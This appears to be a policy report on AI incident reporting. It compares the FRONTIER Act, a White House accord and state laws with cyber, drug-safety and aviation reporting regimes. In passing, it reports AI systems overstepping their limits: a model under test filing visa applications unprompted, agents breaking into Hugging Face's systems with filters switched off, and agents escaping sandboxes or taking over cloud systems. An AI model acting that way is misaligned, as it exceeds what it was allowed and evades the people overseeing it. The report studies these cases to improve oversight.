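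The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of a critical safety incident from California but removes the conditions that made California's so narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach would therefore very likely have been reportable. The injury from the triage tool would not be, because the tool only did its assigned job badly. The bill does not define loss of control, so companies and regulators could still dispute whether it covers smaller events, such as an agent uploading a file without permission.

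Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, and undergo a yearly audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no deadline for incident reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

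The bill defines a large developer differently from California. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Take two companies that have both trained a frontier model:

- One has earned $60 million in three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI. It is large under the bill but not in California, which requires more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
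- The other earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years. It is large in California but not under the bill.

If the bill displaced California's law, the second company would no longer have to give anyone a summary of the risks from internal use of its models. The spending test makes sense for start-ups that raise billions from investors before they sell much, but changing the definition can exempt some companies while bringing others under the rules.

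The Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The sponsors seem to have worried mainly that ordinary models would cross 10^26 as computing became cheaper. If developers instead learned to build equally capable models with less compute, lowering the threshold to cover them would require a new act of Congress.

As introduced, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would leave in place general laws and state rules on how people use AI and on the protection of children. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch*. A suit of that kind under general law could presumably still go ahead.

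Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a court might read the word "new" in the clause as covering only obligations that states adopt after the federal law. On that reading, California could keep its 15-day deadline but could not shorten it to 48 hours.

The bill has been with the House committees on energy and commerce and on science since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the House does not appear to have acted. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow. The update changes Section 9 to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the bill has not passed when the present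 Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The Accord and the October demand

The White House has meanwhile dealt with the companies directly. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump calls it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning.

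A few days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Soon afterwards, on 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models under test had submitted a visa application in May and 19 more in August through the public form on the department's website. The next day Anthropic published a report on several such incidents without naming the systems affected (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

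The Force responded that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, which it called a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

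The demand is not binding by itself. The executive can require private companies to report only under a power it already has, usually from a statute, and the press accounts mention no such power. Aydogan adds that the Force's statement gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty. On 17 October, Clayton seemed to concede that the demand was not binding when, according to MeriTalk, he cited the visa case as a reason the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting.

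The administration can apply pressure indirectly. In an interview that MeriTalk covered, Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, and Ferguson's agency can sue companies over unsafe products. Hiding an incident after the October warning would weaken a company's position in such a case. The president could also require reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in his October 2023 executive order.

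The demand also covers more than the state laws do. The visa applications hurt nobody, so a developer would not have had to report them to California, and the same will be true in New York and Illinois. An American developer in this position therefore faces a strong request from Washington, but no federal or state statute requires it to comply.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Michael to design a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Hoefer notes that this covers more than the Key Practices, which the three agencies published the next day. It may be too broad, because users constantly try to jailbreak public chatbots, and an office that asked for a report of every success would receive more than it could read.

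By early December, Michael's process had not appeared. According to Bloomberg's account of a 12 November meeting, carried in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, he was still working on reporting protocols with the companies, while the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the companies that had signed the Accord and agreed that by 31 December each would have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 minimum standards for internal controls. The Force's recommendations are due in February.

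| Proposal | Recipient of reports | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure standard under the 2025 executive order | Not settled | Would preempt conflicting laws | No standard appears to exist |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department, then congressional leaders for the worst cases | No displacement announced | Introduced in June, no known progress |
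| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in | Bars new state duties in three areas | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November update | Probably the same | Stronger state laws survive | Summary published, full text awaited |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Federal officials | None | No form, deadline or process published |

### The case for one national rule

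The technology industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Incident reporting is a tiny part of the burden, since a developer that has written New York's report has already done nearly all the work for California's.

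CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that one of his examples was online safety laws that demand age checks while restricting the data needed for them. The frontier laws don't create a conflict like that one. They also apply only above 10^26 training operations, so the companies they cover can afford to file the reports.

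A better argument for one rule is that it would make the data comparable. If New York published a yearly summary of incidents, as California must, a reader could not tell whether the two summaries described the same loss of control or two different ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, one office would receive every report and could set the format. But this advantage comes from the common form and recipient, and Congress could create both while still letting the states ask for copies.

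Supporters also have a point about national security, because a federal office can compare an incident with classified information about foreign hackers that a state emergency office generally cannot see. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Both are reasons to send reports to Washington, but states should still receive them too. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports. But attorneys general are law enforcement officials, so Cal OES, which might warn hospitals about a faulty tool, would have to get the report from California's attorney general.

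### The case for letting states differ

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that test approaches for Congress to copy. The record on incident reporting only partly supports him. Three states adopted the same flawed definition of an incident, so they tested little beyond different deadlines. However, the FRONTIER Act's wider definition suggests its drafters had noticed where California's law fell short. California is also still changing its approach. The governor's expert panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which none of the three laws requires. Section 9 as introduced could prevent the legislature from adopting this.

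Fiefia also objects to the length of the freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The three-year limit comes from the June draft. Trahan's summary of the July bill includes no expiry date, and a permanent bar would strengthen Fiefia's objection.

Butler argues that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. Trahan's floor is a step toward this, but it would be hard to apply because someone must decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal law required a report of every loss of control within 72 hours, while California required one within 48 hours but only if someone was injured. California's deadline would be stricter, but the federal law would cover more incidents. If courts compared the laws as a whole, California's might be preempted. If they compared each provision, a company would have to file a federal report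 on every loss of control and a faster state report when someone was injured.

A federal floor would also leave much of the duplicate reporting in place, so it may not satisfy CCIA. California could remove some of it by using SB 53's equivalence clause to accept the federal report, provided the federal rule was at least as strict. Congress could do the same for every state by requiring the Under Secretary to forward reports and states to accept them as filed.

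Opponents of preemption worry most that it will remove state duties without creating federal ones, and the failed moratorium and the 2025 order give them good reason to. The FRONTIER Act addresses this worry by limiting preemption to subjects on which it sets federal rules. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after its sponsors narrowed the clause in this way.

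The bill gives large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their first safety framework. If Section 9 took effect immediately, California could still lose the power to adopt new requirements months before the federal ones applied. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls displacing named state laws a "bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. The post also criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Congress could deal with the timing by suspending each state duty only once the matching federal duty is in force, and restoring it if a court strikes the federal one down.

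### What developers have asked for

The largest developers say they want federal rules, but they have not all asked for preemption. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would be a generous form of equivalence, because neither document has to include California's requirements.

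Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposes compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and letting the government block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". They might notice an incident before the company decided whether to report it, which would make the government less dependent on the company's account. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, rejects the outline as too weak and wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

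Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, thinks requirements for disclosure and outside audits could pass soonest because large developers and safety advocates both support them. Congress could adopt either without first deciding whether to preempt state laws.

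## What cyber incident reporting shows about merging overlapping rules

Cyber incident reporting is the closest precedent for the AI rules. A company that suffers a serious hack has to inform the authorities, often several of them, within days, while its staff are still working out what happened. Legislatures and agencies wrote these duties industry by industry and only later tried to merge them. The United States began trying in 2022, and the European Commission proposed a single portal in 2025. By early December 2026, neither effort had produced a merged system that companies could use.

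### Fifty-two American requirements

Congress set up the Cyber Incident Reporting Council in 2022 to coordinate federal reporting rules. More than 30 departments and agencies took part, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Secret Service. The Council's chair, Robert Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security, told Bloomberg that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization and standardization here", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

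In September 2023, the Council reported that 22 agencies had 45 requirements in force and that agencies had proposed seven more, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). The deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023).

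The definitions also differed, mostly because the rules had different purposes. HIPAA Journal notes that these include protecting national security, economic security, public safety, consumers, investors and privacy. A pipeline regulator wants to know whether gas is still flowing, while a health regulator wants to know whose medical records leaked, so the same attack may interest both, one or neither.

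The Council wrote a model definition that agencies could adopt. An incident is reportable if it leads to any of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems
- a disruption of its business or services
- access to the personal information of a significant number of people
- potential disruption of other critical infrastructure

An incident still under investigation would also count if it could reasonably lead to one of these results. The company would file its first report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident had occurred. Agencies could ask for faster reports about attacks on vital services and allow more time if an incident affected only personal data. The Council also drafted a model form and suggested a single web portal, according to TechTarget (2023).

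The Council asked agencies to adopt its models "wherever practicable", as MeriTalk reports, but it could not change their rules itself. Many agencies could not freely change them either, because Congress had written their deadlines or definitions into separate laws. The Council therefore asked Congress to remove the legal obstacles. Its main achievement was the inventory and the model text, which agencies could compare with their own rules.

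AI regulators could make better use of a model text because they have few rules to replace. The provision on unfinished investigations would be especially useful. California's SB 53 mostly requires reports only when an incident causes death, injury or very large losses, so a developer that finds its agent on someone else's server has no duty to report until it learns that the agent did that much harm. Under the Council's wording, the developer would have to report if serious harm was a reasonable possibility, and could correct the report later.

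### The 2022 Act and its exception

The law that created the Council, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), added another reporting duty by requiring CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write a general rule for important industries. Companies would report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, as MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

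President Biden signed the Act in March 2022, and the final rule was due in the autumn of 2025. CISA missed that date and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review in mid-November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the Act was signed.

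Part of the delay came from the overlap between reporting rules that the Act was meant to reduce. Companies complained that CISA's 2024 proposal would cover too many organisations, flood the agency with minor reports and do little to harmonise the new duty with existing ones, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has since said "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. Nobody outside the government can check this until the rule is published.

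The Act does have a device for avoiding duplicate reports. A company need not report to CISA if it meets three conditions:

1. It already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information.
2. It has to do so within a substantially similar time.
3. CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working method for sharing the reports.

This exception is better designed than the equivalence clause in SB 53, under which California could stop receiving information about incidents. Under CIRCIA, CISA still receives the information, because a company is excused from reporting to it only if the other agency passes its reports on. But the exception has no effect until the agencies have signed an agreement, even if their forms are similar. CISA would need a separate agreement with each agency whose reports it wanted to accept, and would have to confirm each time that the contents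 and deadlines match.

A few agreements between agencies could still remove most of the duplicate reporting. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, reports that the rule would cover about 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Pentagon, nearly a quarter of the organisations in CISA's estimate. A single agreement with the Pentagon could spare them a second report, at least for incidents that both rules cover. An agreement with an agency that supervises a dozen companies would take similar effort but prevent very few duplicate reports.

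The AI incident bills in Congress would raise the same issue, because an AI developer can also be a critical infrastructure company. Suppose a developer's agents take over part of its cloud systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the developer seven days to tell the Commerce Department, while CIRCIA would give it 72 hours to tell CISA. A seven-day deadline is probably not "substantially similar" to a 72-hour one, so the developer would have to report twice. Congress could avoid this by setting the AI deadline at 72 hours and requiring the two agencies to share reports from the day the law takes effect, instead of leaving them to negotiate afterwards.

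### Why the securities rule stays separate

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule would be hard to merge with the others. It gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. According to CNA, the disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations.

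Take a listed company that makes parts for military aircraft. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its staff conclude that hackers have stopped production and copied defence data. On Tuesday the company decides that the incident is material, and at noon on Wednesday it pays a ransom. If CISA's rule were in force as proposed, the company would owe these reports:

| Report | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
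| Defence contract rules | Thursday, 9 a.m. | The Pentagon |
| CIRCIA, incident | Thursday, 9 a.m. | CISA |
| CIRCIA, ransom payment | Thursday, noon | CISA |
| SEC rule | The following Monday | The public |

The company could combine its two reports to CISA, and an agreement between CISA and the Pentagon could remove the need for a separate incident report, but the company would still have to make its SEC disclosure. Under present law, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, both the defence and the securities duties will continue alongside CISA's rule.

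The SEC and CISA need different things from a company that has been attacked. CISA wants technical details that help it warn other targets, and it can keep them confidential, since publishing them would help other attackers. Investors want to know what the attack will cost, and they need to learn it at the same time as everybody else so that insiders can't trade on it. The triggers for reporting differ too. An attack on a small water pump supplier could endanger a city without affecting a large parent company's share price, while a theft of merger plans could matter greatly to investors without affecting public safety.

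The government has dealt with this conflict by changing the order of the reports. The SEC's rule allows a company to delay disclosure if the attorney general finds that disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting*, the Council recommended that agencies consider allowing similar delays, including when a notice could harm a law enforcement investigation.

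An AI regime will face the same choice if it uses one document for both regulators and the public. A report on how an agent escaped its sandbox is most useful to a regulator when it describes the method, but other people could misuse that description. It would be safer to ask for a confidential technical report first and a shorter public account once the developer has fixed the flaw. The public account could reuse the date and description of harm, but it would need its own deadline, or companies might never publish it.

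### A common format for finance

Financial regulators have gone further than others in agreeing on a common format for incident reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, published its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange* (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE covers hacks and other operational failures, such as a payment system that stops working.

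FIRE has 99 information items, 51 of them optional, in four groups: the report and the reporter, the incident, its impact, and its closure. The company completes them in three phases, through an initial, an intermediate and a final report. The initial report might give only the time of the failure and the services affected, and the final report adds the cause and the lessons learned. Software can read the items directly, so a bank could in principle send the same file to supervisors in London, Singapore and New York.

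Each supervisor still decides which incidents to ask about, how soon it wants the report and which items it needs. FIRE therefore separates the fields in a report from the trigger for filing one, much as the OECD's form for AI incidents does. The main difference is that FIRE divides reporting into phases, while the OECD has a single list of 29 criteria and doesn't indicate which ones a company should know on the first day. Splitting that list into phases would make it better suited to a legal duty.

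Adoption of FIRE has been slow, and the FSB cannot oblige its members to use it. No jurisdiction appears to have replaced its own form with the full format, though British regulators said in December 2024 that they had tried to make their proposed incident rules compatible with it. The EU had its own templates before FIRE was ready, because its financial resilience law began to apply in January 2025, three months before the FSB published the final version. By then, banks had built their systems around the EU templates, and few would have wanted to redo the work.

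Perset and colleagues therefore seem right that countries should agree on a common AI reporting format before they build their reporting systems. The European Commission already has a template for incidents with general-purpose AI models, and New York will begin taking reports in January 2027. A common format would be easiest to introduce before developers automate their filings and authorities build databases around the existing forms.

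### Four EU laws and one attack

The EU has fewer cyber reporting rules than the United States, but one attack can still trigger several of them.

| Law | First report | Later reports | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data | 72 hours | Further information as it becomes available | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 Directive, on network security in important sectors | 24 hours | Fuller report at 72 hours, final report a month later | National cyber response team or other competent authority |
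| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Update 72 hours after the first report, final report a month after the update | Financial supervisor |
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), on products with digital parts | 24 hours | Fuller report at 72 hours, then a final report | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

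If hackers lock a hospital's computers and copy its patient records, the hospital reports to its cyber authority under NIS2 and to its data protection authority under the GDPR. If the hackers got in through a flaw in the hospital's firewall, the firewall's manufacturer may also have to report under the CRA.

The EU has merged overlapping incident reporting rules in one area, finance. DORA replaced an earlier incident reporting duty for payment firms, and financial firms follow it instead of the reporting rules in NIS2. This worked because the duties had the same purpose and mostly the same supervisors, so no authority lost information it needed. The GDPR report remained separate. Data protection authorities are independent of financial supervisors and protect the people whose data leaked rather than the stability of the bank.

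The sector rule in Article 73 of the AI Act takes the same approach as DORA. However, DORA replaced rules on very similar events, whereas the AI Act defers to sector laws whose definitions may not cover an AI system's mistakes.

### The dispute over one EU portal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package that would also change data protection and cookie rules. ENISA would run the portal. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* summarises the idea as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would submit its information once and the portal would pass it to every authority entitled to it.

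The portal would have changed less than this suggests. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission changed only how a company submits its NIS2 report, not the duty to notify or the required contents. The hospital would still have to decide whether each law applied and give each authority what its law required, but it would not have to find and log into several websites.

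The main difficulty was not technical. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises a February 2026 workshop with more than 150 participants from the member states, and concludes that a portal could accommodate different legal requirements and national arrangements. According to *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission and ENISA also offered to keep companies' direct ties with national regulators and to give governments a formal role in designing and overseeing the portal.

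France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden still opposed it. They gave their reasons in March in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026):

- A report to a national cyber response team is often also a request for help, and companies, especially small ones, trust teams they know.
- Most organisations operate in one or a few countries, so an EU portal would complicate reporting for them without simplifying much.
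- A single store of incident reports from 27 countries would be a very attractive target for hackers, and its failure could stop reporting everywhere.
- Processing reports is a national responsibility.

The six governments wanted the EU to align deadlines and templates first, then adopt common definitions and a common set of data. Instead of the portal, they suggested an ENISA website that would tell companies where to report without collecting anything. Together these countries have more than 60 percent of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council, where national governments vote.

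The point about help is the strongest, since a company under attack needs someone to call more than it needs to file a report. The governments' claim about where organisations operate is plausible, but they gave no figures for it. Luxembourg, by contrast, welcomed the portal, provided that it worked with national tools and did not change how national authorities handled reports, according to comments published by the Council of the EU.

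The position the Council settled on 21 October 2026 would replace the Commission's EU portal with one national entry point in each country, an EU information point, and provisions for a more harmonised framework and for cross-border incidents, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A hospital in one country would gain about as much from this as from the Commission's portal, but a company attacked in five countries might have to use five portals instead of one.

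The Council's text would also require companies to report a leak of personal data only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Fewer reportable leaks would mean less duplication, but the deadline would no longer match the 72-hour stage in NIS2. Easing each rule separately can therefore make the reports harder to merge.

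None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when the Council made its announcement. The portal's savings are also uncertain. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at 5 billion euros by 2029, but this is for the whole package, including the cookie and data rules.

The Commission's portal apparently would not have accepted reports under the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the portal to accept them, and for a single template and better aligned deadlines. It complained that the current timelines force companies to file updates too early.

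The six governments' objections apply differently to AI. Frontier developers are few, sell in every EU country and already report to one EU body, the AI Office, so there are few national practices to disrupt. For hospital tools and other high-risk systems, the national authority is closer to the people harmed and to the company that made the tool, so a national portal would suit these systems well. The security objection is stronger for frontier AI, because its incident reports may describe methods of escape or attack that work.

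### The victim's report and the developer's report

Even a perfect cyber portal would not produce the report that an AI regulator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that cyber reporting assumes there is an attacker and a victim, and that the victim reports. AI safety reporting is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system, so the company responsible for the system has to report. Pustozerova and colleagues add that security reports need more information about the attacker.

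The Hugging Face hack illustrates the difference. Hugging Face, as the victim, could describe how the intruders got in and which systems they reached, but at first it did not know they were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could describe the models, the limits it had set and the filters it had switched off. A regulator would need both accounts to understand the event, so neither company's report could replace the other's. The two reports could share a date, a list of affected systems and an incident number so that an official could match them.

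The existing cyber forms could also collect some of what AI regulators want. CISA revised its voluntary form on 9 November 2026, adding questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can spot links between attacks. According to MeriTalk, the form covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An AI agent that breaks into systems without instructions might fit the hacking category, or the insider category if it attacks its own developer, but neither category shows that an AI system acted on its own. CISA helped write the federal definition of a control incident, so it could add a question about this without waiting for Congress or for its own final rule.

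## How voluntary and compulsory reporting were joined in medicine, aviation and climate disclosure

Medicine, aviation and climate disclosure have gone further than cybersecurity in combining voluntary and compulsory reporting. Drug companies send nearly the same electronic file to regulators on several continents, and European aviation authorities keep both kinds of report in one system. Some countries have turned a voluntary climate framework into law. This took years, and the evidence that these fields agreed on formats is stronger than the evidence that making reports compulsory improved them.

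### One format for drug reactions

An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended response to a medicine. Suppose a woman in Chicago develops liver failure after taking a new pill. Her doctor may report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, but does not have to. If the manufacturer hears of the case, the company must report it, normally within 15 days if the reaction is serious and the drug's label does not mention it. If the company also sells the pill in Europe and Japan, it must report the case there too.

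The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, wrote E2B, a common list of data fields for reports of drug reactions. *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), dates the first version to 1997, with minor revisions in 2000 and 2001. The EU opened its drug reaction database, which the EMA runs, in December 2001 and made electronic reporting compulsory in 2005, according to ICH (2026). *FDA Issues Final Rule on Submitting Adverse Event Reports* (Gaffney, 2014) describes the FDA's later rule ending paper reports from companies, a change the agency had wanted since 2009.

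The format then needed an overhaul. The ICH finished a third version in November 2012, but regulators still had to adopt it (Gaffney, 2012, *ICH Releases Final Safety Reporting Guidelines for International Adoption*). Regulators adopted it at very different speeds.

| Authority | Accepts the third version from | Accepts nothing else from |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2016 | April 2019 |
| EU | November 2017 | June 2022 |
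| Brazil | Late 2020 | Early 2026 |
| United States | January 2024 | October 2026, for files sent through the FDA's gateway |

The United States therefore took almost 14 years to make the agreed text compulsory. During the changeover, a global company had to produce reports in both the old and new versions. The old version marked a whole case as serious or not, while the new one marks each reaction separately. If the woman in Chicago also had a mild rash, an old report would not show which reaction was the serious one, and conversion software cannot add that afterwards. ICH warns that converting old reports affects data quality, and the EU cited this problem when it set a final date.

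The third version also lets a company enter a code for why information is missing. Sidhu and colleagues want something similar for AI incidents, with tick boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown". The FDA expects the new version to improve the data and make them easier to analyse, but its *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) cites no measurement of the improvement.

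The common format has a core that every authority shares and fields that each region adds, because negotiation could not remove some legal differences. Each regulator publishes a guide to its own fields, and the ICH intends these guides not to conflict. The company enters the Chicago case in its database once, then exports a file for each authority with the right additions. Each authority's computer returns an acknowledgement, and the company has to check that every file got through.

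Within Europe, a company meets its legal duty to report with one submission to the EMA's database, and national regulators work from the same record. Six governments rejected a central portal of this sort for cyber incidents, partly because organisations that report them often need help. Companies rarely need help when they report a drug reaction, since the patient's doctors are already treating her. Reports from frontier AI developers are probably more like drug reports in this respect, except when an agent is still operating outside its developer's control.

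Companies that cannot produce the electronic file can type their reports into an FDA web portal, and the EU and Brazil have similar tools. Brazil's experience may be the most useful for a country starting late. Before it joined the ICH in 2018, it had a national system and a separate one in the state of São Paulo, and neither could handle the common format. It replaced both with software that about 100 national regulators now use, supplied by the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala. The OECD could offer similar software, based on its 29 criteria, to countries without an AI reporting system.

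The ICH defines what counts as a reportable case in a companion guideline, separate from the reporting format, so regulators can change a definition without rebuilding their databases. A revised edition of that guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). AI legislators could separate the two in the same way, by putting the reporting trigger in the statute and the data fields in a technical annex.

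### Most reactions still go unreported

A shared format makes a report easier to send, but somebody still has to notice an adverse drug reaction and decide to report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies typically estimated how many reactions occurred, for example by monitoring patients closely, and compared this with the number reported to the authorities. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and half of the studies fell between 82 and 98 percent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 percent. The methods varied a good deal, so these figures are rough estimates.

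Requiring doctors to report does not seem to solve under-reporting. Swedish law requires them to report serious drug reactions, yet Bäckström and colleagues (2004) found in 1,349 patient records from five hospitals that 86 percent of the reactions that should have been reported had never reached the regulator. This is only a little better than the median for all countries, and the two figures come from different kinds of study, so they don't show whether the Swedish duty had any effect.

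Compulsory reporting by companies produces far more reports than voluntary reporting. Device manufacturers, which are required to report, submit an estimated 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's reporting system, according to an analysis cited by Wei and Heim. Companies have compliance departments and can be fined, while doctors have to fit reporting around seeing patients. But a company can only report what somebody tells it, so compulsory reporting depends on voluntary reporting.

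AI developers are in the same position after they release a model, because the hospital or bank that uses it may see the harm first. A survey for the European Commission found that 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a government agency, according to Wei and Heim. A law that makes developers report could therefore also require them and the companies that build on their models to give users an easy way to complain.

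CSET concludes that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends using mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents together, under a common standard, because each has gaps when used alone.

### A duty for accidents and an invitation for the rest

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the compulsory rules for air accidents in an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and must investigate. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. ICAO defines an accident by its result, such as a death, a serious injury or major damage to the aircraft. An incident is anything else that "affects or could affect the safety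 of operation" (quoted in Wei and Heim).

The accident rules alone did not prevent a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and barely missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

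The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975 and soon gave it to NASA to run. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may ask for more detail before removing anything that would identify the reporter. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person filed within ten days. According to Wei and Heim, the system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year. By the late 2010s it was receiving close to 100,000 a year.

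The number of voluntary reports that NASA receives about aviation doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. People choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to, since filing can protect them from it. A rise in reports about one airport may therefore reflect a new hazard or a local campaign to encourage reporting. NASA warns against using the reports to calculate how common a problem is. Regulators use the reports to discover problems, and they count accidents separately.

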